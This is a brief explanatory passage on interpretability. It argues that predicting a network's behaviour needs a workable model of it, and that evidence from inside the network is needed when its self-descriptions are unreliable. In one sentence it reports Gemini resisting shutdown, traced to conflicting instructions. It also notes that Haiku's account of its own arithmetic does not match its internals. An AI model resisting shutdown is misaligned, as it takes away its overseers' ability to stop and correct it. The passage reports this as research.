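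Predicting what a network will do on a new kind of input requires a model of the network that a person or program can reason with, but that model doesn't have to describe the network's internals. For Gemini's resistance to shutdown, one sentence about conflicting instructions was enough, and researchers got it from Gemini's written reasoning. But Haiku's description of its addition as carrying a 1 doesn't match what researchers found inside it. When a network's description of itself is unreliable and several explanations fit its behaviour, researchers need evidence from inside the network to choose between them.
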